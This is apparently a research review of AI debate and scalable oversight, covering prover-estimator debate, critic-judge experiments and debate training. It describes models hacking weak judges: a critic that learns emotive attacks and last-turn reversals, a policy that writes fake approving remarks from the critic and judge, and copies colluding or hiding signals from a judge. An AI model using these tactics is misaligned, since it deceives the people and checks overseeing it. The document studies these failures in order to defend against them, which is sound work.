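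The theorem proves that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it needs access to the truth at every step, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find an equally good estimator another way. The researchers recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always faces a strong response. The bound on the estimator's size also grows by a factor of about eight with each extra subclaim per level, reaching roughly a billion at ten subclaims. This growth is a problem because giving several pieces of evidence for a conclusion is a natural way to make it stable.

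It is also unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. In a 2025 post about the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest supporting each claim with independent pieces of evidence, but then someone has to determine whether the evidence is independent. A mathematical proof usually fails if any step is wrong, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use prover–estimator debate for less exact ones.

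Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the post but argued that the protocol doesn't solve the physics examples. The original problem was to tell long, honest arguments from obfuscated ones. It was always possible to reject anything that might be obfuscated, and the stability condition excludes many of the honest arguments she wanted to keep. Her criticism is more about usefulness than safety, since a protocol that rejects too much is still an improvement for a developer who mainly fears rewarding persuasive mistakes.

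Systematic human error also remains a problem for safety. The theorem treats human judgements at the leaves as the truth. One commenter imagined people who always find negative-sounding claims improbable and positive-sounding ones probable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so it could word them to exploit this bias. The estimator might try to predict the biased judgements, but people's judgements of related claims can contradict one another, so the prover could catch the estimator either disagreeing with people or being inconsistent. Irving agreed that this was a big issue and said protocols might be able to withstand some kinds of systematic error.

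### Combining imitation and debate

Hubinger proposes choosing between amplification and debate by using imitation where it works and debate where it doesn't. Debate has advantages on questions with many possible answers. Irving and colleagues note that if a judge can compare two holiday destinations, a two-statement debate is enough to find the best one, because one debater names a destination and the other can name any rival. Amplification has to build a tree of comparisons, which takes ten levels for 1,024 destinations.

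In *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, Hubinger has the amplified overseer, a person with access to the model, play both sides:

1. The overseer gives a first argument, including an answer to the question.
2. The overseer decides whether this is sufficient. If it is, the exchange ends.
3. Otherwise, the overseer argues for the other side, and the two sides alternate until an argument is sufficient.
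4. The overseer decides which side's arguments were more helpful.

Training then combines three signals. The model learns to imitate the overseer's outputs, receives a reward for the winning side's arguments and a penalty for the losing side's, and receives a further penalty if tools that inspect its internal workings find signs of catastrophic behaviour. When every first answer is sufficient, the procedure is pure imitative amplification, and it resembles debate more as the exchanges get longer. Developers can also reduce the weight of the debate reward over time, so that the process ends in imitation and approaches HCH.

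The rock-paper-scissors example was originally an objection to this scheme. The model's words reach the debate through a person who isn't playing to win, so the equilibrium may differ from that of ordinary debate. Hubinger replied that he mostly wants the process to end in imitation, so he isn't much concerned about reaching exactly the same equilibrium. He also expects the model to eventually become nearly identical to the amplified overseer, which would remove most of the difference.

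Another commenter noted that with a weak model, the overseer might never be satisfied and the exchange might never end. The opposite failure, in which the overseer accepts a persuasive mistake as sufficient, is more worrying for judge hacking, because no opposing argument appears and the model learns to imitate the mistake. If the first side also gets the winner's reward whenever the exchange ends early, training directly favours first answers that merely seem sufficient. Developers could withhold the reward in those cases and force a debate on a random sample of accepted first answers.

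## Choosing a critic that is stronger than the judge

Debate helps only if the critic can find the proposer's mistake and the judge can recognise that the critic is right. Developers therefore want a critic more capable than the judge. But a judge who can't fully check an answer often can't fully check a criticism of it either, and has to decide how much to trust the critic. The more the judge defers, the more the reward depends on the critic's errors. A critic in training can also learn to exploit that deference.

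### Information hidden from the judge

Many early debate experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Typically, only the debaters could read a long story, so an honest debater could win by presenting the decisive passage. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate beat consultancy under these conditions, but the advantage weakened when the judge could read the story too.

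In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, where a weaker judge could see the whole problem. The gains over consultancy were smaller, so some of the earlier gains probably came from retrieving evidence, which is easier than helping a judge follow difficult reasoning.

Assigning the consultant a side makes consultancy look worse than it would if the model could argue for the answer it believed. Open consultancy is a fairer baseline for debate because the model chooses its own answer.

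Hidden information is still relevant to oversight. A person with ten minutes to assess an agent's million-token record can't read most of it, and so is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the story. If a critic quotes the line where the agent deleted a failing test, that person can easily look it up. The earlier results may carry over better to such cases than to a short proof that the judge can read but not understand.

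### Adding a critic when everything is visible

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps when the judge can see both the problem and the proposed answer. A strong model answered a question. A second copy of the model read the answer, decided whether to agree and gave its reasons. After two more rounds of argument, a weaker model from the same family decided whether the answer was correct. The baseline was open consultancy. None of the models were trained during the experiment.

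The first results covered five pairings of debater and judge, three on 976 competitive programming problems and two on the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A later version added three pairings on competition mathematics.

The researchers scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1. The F1 score for a label, "correct" or "wrong", is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers given that label that deserve it) and recall (the share of answers deserving that label that receive it). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so it penalises a judge who accepts every answer. If 60.8% of answers are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

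The table gives differences in macro-F1, in percentage points. The last column compares a judge who sees the answer and one critique with a judge who sees only the answer.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debate over consultancy | One critique over answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +14.0 |
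| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +2.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +15.5 | +6.8 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +6.4 | −2.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | 0.0 |

In the original five pairings, debate clearly beat consultancy in three and made no detectable difference in two. In those three, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, while the share of correct answers it rejected barely changed. Accepting fewer wrong answers helps training more than rejecting fewer correct ones would, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

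The logic results are especially encouraging for weak judges. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, so Zhou's method of having the judge commit to its own answer first would have rejected nearly every correct solution. After reading one critique, the same judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.90. A good critique can apparently help a judge assess answers it couldn't have produced.

The mathematics results are weaker than the comparison with consultancy suggests. For Qwen3.5-122B, hearing the proposer defend its answer lowered the judge's macro-F1 from 0.641 to 0.535, and avoiding that drop accounted for about two thirds of debate's 15.5-point gain over consultancy. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy but did no better than showing the judge the answer alone. The relevant comparison for a developer who already uses direct judging is in the last column, where a critic helped in only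 one of the three mathematics pairings.

The size of the gains also depended on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt cut debate's advantage on the first code pairing from 14.0 points to 7.3, because consultancy improved while debate hardly changed. The original prompt had encouraged scepticism and made the judge reject many more correct answers. Adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap in this pairing, so debate's advantage probably didn't come only from the extra computation.

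One commenter objected that debate can score higher on macro-F1 just because it makes a judge's verdicts more balanced. If half of all answers are correct, a judge who guesses at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50 when accepting half of them, but about 0.40 when accepting 90%. Elasky and colleagues responded by calculating Youden's J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. Random guessing scores 0 on this measure, however many answers the judge accepts. Debate still beat consultancy significantly on Youden's J in five of the eight pairings, so the objection doesn't explain the main result.

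The same commenter argued that this was not adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree and had no incentive to win. Elasky and colleagues accepted that description. Their results therefore support giving a judge an independent review, but they don't support the claim that competition between two debaters makes honesty the best strategy.

### The gap between critic and judge

Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. In all five original pairings, the debater was more accurate when it only had to assess an answer (76–91%) than when it had to produce one alone (60–74%). These include the two pairings in which debate didn't help, so this advantage can't explain why debate helped in the others.

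The critic–judge classification gap was a better guide to whether debate would help. It is the macro-F1 of the critic's decisions to agree or disagree, minus the judge's macro-F1 when it sees only the problem and the answer. The gap was clearly positive in the three pairings where debate helped, slightly negative for gpt-oss, and only 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pairing. The critics in the last two pairings could add almost nothing to the judge's assessment.

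According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed a sample of the judges' written reasoning for signs that a judge had done its own derivation. In the three successful pairings, judges had done so in at least 78% of correct verdicts in every format. In the other two, judges checked less often when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% of the time when it saw only an answer but 16% when it also saw a critique, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61% to 25%. These judges mostly summarised what the participants had written.

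Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and five pairings are too few to separate these explanations.

### Two objections, one checked and one not

A programming problem called "Construct a tree" shows how a critic can help. The program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. A node's subtree consists of that node and everything below it. The smallest sum comes from a star, in which all the other nodes are children of the root. The root's subtree contains n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains one, for a total of 2n − 1.

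The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and a trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program. It never questioned the program's rule. The critic pointed out the star and gave a failing input, n = 3 and s = 3. The judge worked out the bound for itself, saw that the smallest possible sum was 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the program.

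In another case, the gpt-oss proposer wrote a program that used a correct formula for n ≥ 1 but failed at n = 0. The critic correctly identified this failure. The program had no special case for zero, so its loop never ran, a variable kept its starting value of 1, and the program printed 4. The judge's table of checks included n = 0 but relied on a special case that wasn't in the code, and the judge rejected the objection with high confidence. Elasky and colleagues say the judge treated the exchange as testimony to reconcile instead of claims to check against the program.

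The judge could check each objection with a small, specific test. Developers should therefore instruct critics to give a counterexample, a line number or a calculation wherever possible. They also shouldn't rely on a model's written account of a check that a tool can perform. A judge with a computer, for example, could have run the second program at n = 0.

Specific objections can still mislead the judge. In early trials on mathematics problems, models often reached the correct answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could correctly attack the reasoning and lead the judge to reject a correct answer. The problem persisted on newly released olympiad questions, so memorised answers were probably not the whole explanation. Elasky and colleagues suggest grading the steps of a solution against a rubric, so that each criticism concerns something the judge has been asked to assess.

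### When the critic is wrong

The later results suggest that the judges were less independent than their written reasoning implied. The judge's recall was much lower when the critic was wrong, in the pairings for which Elasky and colleagues report these figures.

| Debater and judge | Judge's recall when critic is right | Judge's recall when critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
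| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Some of this drop is unsurprising, because questions the critic fails on are likely to be harder for the judge too. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges, including the Qwen3.5-35B judge that seemed to check nearly everything, were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to check the solution themselves. The review of written reasoning covered only correct verdicts, so it provides little evidence of how judges behave when a critic misleads them.

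Rubber stamping would also make the classification gap a less impressive predictor. If a judge always adopts the critic's verdict, its improvement over judging alone equals the gap by definition. In the successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A developer could probably have gotten most of the gain by using the critic's verdict as the reward, without a judge.

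A separate judge is worth keeping mainly for cases where the critic is wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose the middle row of the table gives the judge's chance of reaching the right verdict. If the critic is right 90% of the time, the judge is right 83% of the time. If training moves the policy towards answers on which the critic is right only half the time, the judge's accuracy falls to 67%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

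### An audit before deployment

Elasky and colleagues propose auditing a critic on a small labelled sample of the intended task before using debate to label answers. Their audit has two parts:

1. Compare the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with the verdicts of the judge when it sees only the answer. If the critic is no better, debate is unlikely to help.
2. Run short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If it only paraphrases them, extra rounds of rebuttal are unlikely to solve the problem.

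The rubber-stamping results suggest that developers could also give the judge false objections to correct answers and confident endorsements of wrong ones, then measure how often it resists. Reading transcripts is not enough, because the n = 0 judge's output looked like careful checking. Developers should also repeat the comparison on answers selected for the judge's approval, as they would when testing a judge on its own.

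While running debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the researchers found mismatches between the written specifications and the tests used to grade programs. When a critic disagrees with a reference label, a person should therefore check both the specification and the tests before counting the disagreement as the critic's error.

The audit can also save money. On the successful pairings, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and the judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. One answer and one critique were enough for labelling, although rebuttals might still be useful in training. Irving gives a possible reason for the rebuttals' small effect in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He says current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning, whereas people can exchange dozens or hundreds of points in a long debate.

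### Which model should be the critic?

A copy of the policy is the obvious candidate because it has the same abilities as the proposer and can improve along with it. All the successful experiments described above used one. But a copy may miss a mistake for the same reason that the proposer made it. The critics in those experiments erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but other causes are possible.

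An earlier model that the developer has tested and trusts is less likely to cooperate with the proposer against the judge. It also stays fixed, so an audit of it remains valid for longer, but the policy keeps improving. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. An old critic may therefore lose its advantage as the policy becomes more capable, which is when developers most need it.

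Irving compares training against a fixed opponent to learning Go by playing one weak player. A model trained this way learns moves that exploit that player, then loses badly to a strong one. He has noticed a milder version in his own play after too many games against weaker opponents. A frozen critic creates the same incentive, because training rewards the policy for finding objections the critic never raises.

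A separate model, perhaps from another developer, may make different mistakes, but developers should measure whether it does. Zhou's judges came from three model families and still jointly accepted 55% of wrong answers. A commenter on the experiments by Elasky and colleagues also noted a possible drawback, that a judge may better understand a critic from its own family. The researchers planned to test critics from other families, and expected shared blind spots to matter more than ease of understanding.

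For most developers, a copy of the policy is the practical critic to start with, because few will have another model as capable. They could then ask a trusted older model and a separate model to check a sample of the copy's endorsements. A single valid objection from either of these weaker critics would be valuable there, and neither would be the policy's only opponent.

### Shared blind spots

How much a critic adds depends on which mistakes it misses, as well as how many. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, the judge alone would miss 40% of the wrong ones, and the critic would miss 20% of them. Assume the judge recognises every valid objection, relies on its own assessment when the critic raises none, and accepts all correct answers.

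If the judge and the critic make independent mistakes, they both miss 40% × 20% = 8% of wrong answers. If the judge would also have missed everything the critic misses, they both miss 20%. The developer then trains the policy to imitate the accepted answers, as in the example at the start of the report.

| Set-up | Wrong answers accepted before training | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 40% | 79% |
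| Critic with the same blind spots | 20% | 88% |
| Critic with independent mistakes | 8% | 95% |

Even the critic with the same blind spots is an improvement. After one round, however, the judge and the critic both miss every remaining wrong answer. Even in the best case, the share of wrong answers that the scheme accepts has risen to 100%, so running the same checks again won't find any more.

The developer can estimate the overlap in advance by recording which wrong answers each model misses on a labelled sample. Using two critics that each catch 80% of mistakes may help little more than using one if both catch the same 80%.

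### Collusion between proposer and critic

Collusion here means that the proposer and critic behave in a way that benefits both at the judge's expense. They may not need to communicate or intend it. Suppose a critic can endorse an answer or object to it, and the judge responds as follows:

| Answer | Chance of acceptance if critic endorses | Chance of acceptance if critic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 80% |
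| Wrong but persuasive | 90% | 60% |

If the critic earns one point whenever the judge agrees with it, it earns an average of 0.9 points for endorsing the persuasive mistake and 0.4 for objecting to it. The critic therefore learns to endorse the mistake, and the proposer learns to produce it.

Strict competition, in which the critic earns a point only when the judge rejects the answer, removes this incentive. Objecting to the mistake then earns 0.4 points on average, and endorsing it earns 0.1. But objecting to a correct answer also earns more than endorsing it, 0.2 points compared with 0.05. The critic therefore learns to object to everything, so the fact that it objects gives the judge no information, and the judge has to assess the content of each objection.

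Elasky and colleagues propose an intermediate reward scheme for future training. When the critic and proposer disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both are penalised if they are wrong and receive nothing otherwise. This discourages joint mistakes, but someone has to discover that both models are wrong, and the judge may be unable to do so on questions without reference answers.

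More capable models might also cooperate deliberately. Two copies of one model could predict each other's behaviour well enough to coordinate without communicating, or could hide signals in ordinary wording. A zero-sum reward gives them no incentive to cooperate, but a model that had acquired some other goal might still let its copy's mistakes pass. To counter this, developers can plant known errors in answers and reward critics for reporting them. They can also have another model rephrase the proposer's answer, which may remove hidden signals. Both measures could fail, because a critic might learn to distinguish planted errors from real ones or rely on a signal that survives rephrasing.

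### Human judges with AI assistance

People can also use model-written criticism without a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites two studies in which such criticism helped people find mistakes, one on summaries (Saunders et al., 2022) and one on code written by models (McAleese et al., 2024). The critics sometimes described problems that didn't exist. A person then has to either spend time disproving the false objection or defer to it.

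Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In a later study by Carro and colleagues, debates did help people, many of whom began with a false belief. The tasks and debaters differed too much between the two studies to show what makes assistance work.

The two conditions that Elasky and colleagues propose are a sensible starting point for testing people, although the evidence for them comes from models. Developers can first compare the critic's verdicts with those of people working alone under the same time limit. Whether evaluators check the criticism is harder to measure, but developers can record whether they run a suggested counterexample or open the cited passage. Developers can also include false criticism in a sample of cases. If evaluators usually accept it, a more persuasive critic will make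 their verdicts less reliable.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on stronger systems

If each new model needs a stronger critic, people may eventually rely on a chain of AI systems that none of them can check directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

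Yudkowsky's claim is partly about institutions, so a protocol that works in theory wouldn't be enough to refute it. Someone would still have to choose that protocol, pay for it and keep using it when a less careful competitor could move faster.

Irving disagrees, but he also told 80,000 Hours that none of the methods now in use can be relied on to work at scale. He argues that the obfuscated arguments problem could affect any form of scalable oversight, including amplification and methods in which a model critiques its own work. Making the critic stronger helps only if it gets better at finding flaws in obfuscated arguments, not just at constructing such arguments.

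He is also unsure whether slightly weaker models can supervise their successors. If a model behaves well enough, it might give its successor a good training signal, and each generation could correct the small faults of the last. But early reward hacking could distort the signal and make later models worse. Some training methods might lead to bad behaviour even if they start well.

Irving distrusts the assumption that good behaviour will carry over to much more capable systems. He recalls that Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind, had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He thinks the move beyond human ability could be a similar change of domain, for which developers have no data.

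He proposes studying these failures in mathematical models and small experiments before they appear in the most capable systems. He wants AI development to slow down now, partly because the methods that work may be more expensive than those that don't. He suggests that developers might be able to use a method that is two to ten times slower during a temporary pause.

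## Training models by debate and watching for judge hacking

Elasky and colleagues tested critics that had never been trained to win debates. In a training run the critic learns too, and its main reward is the judge's verdict. It may get better at finding mistakes, or only at convincing the judge that it has found one.

### How one debate trains the policy

Kenton and colleagues use a single policy for both roles, with a different prompt for each. In the two-turn version, a debate runs as follows:

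1. The proposer reads a mathematics problem, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge, which stays the same throughout training, reads the problem, solution and critique and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

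Neither the judge nor the opponent sees a player's private reasoning, and none of the three sees the reference answer. The judge is told to ignore persuasive language and to rule only on the final answer, even if the reasoning behind it is flawed. Ruling only on the answer makes the judge's task harder, because even after the critic exposes a bad step, the judge may still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer is right.

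For each problem in a batch, the training program picks one turn at random to train. It generates the earlier turns once, then samples several versions of the chosen turn and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. Only the chosen turns affect the update. About half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic, and both halves contribute to the same update. In the three-turn version, the proposer also writes a rebuttal, which earns the same reward as its solution.

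At deployment, only the proposer's first answer is kept. The later turns are there to make the training reward more accurate, so Kenton and colleagues mostly don't mind what the critic says, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt, and they accept that it may lie. A developer who wants to run whole debates after deployment, to catch a model misbehaving, does have to care what the critic says, because two copies of a model that is already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

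The most important measure of debate training is therefore the accuracy of the proposer's answers. The judge's accuracy matters as a means of improving the proposer's, but one can rise while the other falls.

### Early training on short stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from training debaters. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debated multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. One copy had to defend the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, then a second speech after reading both.

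The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and fine-tuned it on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time.

During training, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each of its turns. The researchers played out every branch and scored each speech by the judge's average final confidence across the branches that followed it. A modified form of DPO then made the higher-scoring speech more likely, taking into account the difference in scores.

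Over training, the model's win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants also became more persuasive with training, winning about half their cases, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

Refutation seems to have contributed little to this result. Averaged over all checkpoints, the judge's accuracy was 68% with a single consultant and 72% when the researchers combined its separate verdicts on two consultants, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy was 75% when the judge read both consultants side by side, and 77% in debate, the only format in which the models could respond to each other. The judge did just as well on one-turn debates, which left no room for a reply.

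Training did change how the models used evidence. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this decrease was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Unsupported claims probably look weak against an opponent who quotes the story, so debaters had a reason to quote it too.

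Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so they couldn't test whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate. Quotations were also unusually valuable because the judge didn't know the story.

### Optimising the proposer and critic separately

Arcadia Alignment let the proposer choose its answers and used best-of-n to imitate the effects of training. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. This takes about 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and costs roughly $500 per question. The weaker judge then estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

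These combinations let the group vary the optimisation pressure on the proposer and critic independently. An optimised critic picks the one of m critiques that lowers the judge's score most. An optimised proposer picks the one of n solutions that scores highest after criticism. For example, a solution might score 0.9 after a typical critique but 0.2 after the most damaging of ten, so it would be a strong choice only against an unoptimised critic.

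Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone led to judge hacking on both competitive programming and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Adding a critic reduced the hacking in both domains. The judge accepted fewer of the selected solutions, and more of them were correct.

Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and the ARC-AGI puzzles, but on Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and made the judge more favourable to the proposer. This may be because the judge couldn't run the proof checker, so it had little protection against a confident explanation of why a step worked. On Lean, extra thinking also seems to help more than extra argument. When the group gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the critique and rebuttal, debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but worse on Lean.

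Optimising the critic made no clear difference to accuracy in any of the three subjects. The result is inconclusive because the estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on a few critiques. The effect also varied by question. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger selection helped by finding critiques with a numerical counterexample. On another, even the best critiques lacked one, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

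One of the successful counterexamples was miscalculated. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer guessed a formula from a single sample case. A weak critique tried N = 2 and M = 1 and calculated 6, which agreed with the formula, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique tried the same case but calculated 4, and the judge lowered the chance to zero.

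The true value is 5. The first step reaches one end of a three-point path, and walking from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The formula was wrong, but the judge rejected it because of a critique with bad arithmetic. The same kind of critique could have led the judge to reject a correct program.

A follow-up comment on the group's post compared two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. Much of the apparent benefit of adversarial pressure may therefore come from giving the judge several chances to notice a problem.

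### Better answers from a less accurate judge

Best-of-n can only select among critiques the model already writes, but training can make a rare tactic routine. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the critic learned such a tactic. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model debated competition mathematics problems before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B.

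The proposer's accuracy rose during training and finished above the level reached with the judge alone but below the level reached with ground-truth rewards, although the comparison used only one random seed. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In a longer debate, where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct at first and then condemn it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers.

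This tactic worked because the critic spoke last. A critic that speaks last can adapt its attack to what the proposer has said, and the judge hears no reply. Simultaneous closing statements would remove this advantage. Penalising the critic whenever the proposer shows that an objection was spurious might also help, but someone would still have to decide whether the proposer had shown it.

Answers can improve while the judge gets worse. In a hypothetical case, a policy is right 80% of the time, and a critic's attacks make the judge much harsher.

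| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verdicts that are right | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild critic | 90% | 60% | 80% | 30 points |
| Harsh critic | 30% | 5% | 43% | 25 points |

With the harsh critic, the judge is wrong more often than it is right. But reinforcement learning depends on how an answer's reward compares with the alternatives, and a correct answer still earns more on average than a wrong one. The last column gives this difference in average reward (Youden's J) in points. For a simple policy that chooses between a correct and a wrong answer, the average update is proportional to the difference, so learning would be only a sixth slower.

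This tolerance would end if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, because the difference would then be zero and the proposer would learn nothing.

### A lone judge and a debate compared

The experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the strongest test so far because it trains a capable model on problems the model often gets wrong. The model started slightly below its judge and soon overtook it. The table gives the highest accuracy on held-out problems.

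| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge after a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Reference answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence. The four debate runs also differed in their word limits and prompts, so they weren't exact repetitions.

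The 2-point difference matters less than what happened later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak and the judge's verdicts became less informative. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and held steady for many more steps, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. When there are no reference answers to show when to stop training, a policy whose accuracy stays near its peak is safer than one whose accuracy peaks and then falls.

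Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Two changes to the lone-judge set-up that needed fewer resources than debate failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking, because the judge also preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring short numbered steps lowered the peak, and the decline that followed was steeper.

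### What the policy learned to write

When trained with the lone judge, the policy began to fill its solutions with imaginary remarks from the critic and the judge approving its work. Its prompt mentioned an opponent, although none existed in that set-up. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

A problem about a secretary typing letters shows how this worked. During the day, a boss puts nine letters on the secretary's pile in numerical order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to find how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 remain. It assumed that letter 9 would always arrive next and be typed first. It then wrote approving comments on behalf of the critic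 and the judge, adding "Easy win." The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

But letter 9 may have been typed before lunch, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9. Adding these up over every choice of remaining letters gives 704. A real critic could have exposed the mistake in one sentence by asking when letter 9 arrives.

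In the debate runs, the impersonations did not develop. The proposer still took unjustified shortcuts, but the critic learned to point them out. In one problem, the proposer needed a cubic equation to have three positive roots but checked only a condition that was necessary but not sufficient. Within its 100-word limit, the critic explained that the cubic had only one real root at the proposed minimum, so that minimum was unattainable, and the judge ruled against the proposer.

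Other critiques were less useful. Some complained about supposed ambiguities in the question, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex, and these occasionally won a vote but rarely a majority. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when its prompt described it as an honest broker who should confirm correct solutions. It ended up behaving the same way as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against every solution, because the reward had overridden the instructions.

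### Word limits on the critic

The debate runs stayed stable only because the researchers restricted the critic. In preliminary runs with no word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. This is the extreme case in which every answer gets a similarly low reward.

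They settled on limits of 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and a penalty proportional to the excess enforced it. The limit applied only to the visible text, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. Training and peak accuracy were similar at all three lengths. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used more bold type and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy did not fall.

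Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training with current models unless something restrains the players. A word limit is easy to add, but it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Explaining a flaw in a long proof or a large program may take more than 150 words. Developers would have to find the right limit for each task, and they would need some labelled answers to check whether it works.

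The critic may struggle more to communicate the truth than to find it. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the critic on ground-truth labels while keeping the model that wrote the solutions fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well. When its reward instead depended on persuading the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

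### Weaker judges and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving a problem itself. Judge hacking then happened faster. Adding a critic slowed it, and adding a third turn for the proposer's rebuttal slowed it further. With both a critique and a rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critique alone.

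In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the stronger judge, because its verdicts were already reliable. Rebuttals therefore seem most useful when the judge is easy to sway, at least on mathematics.

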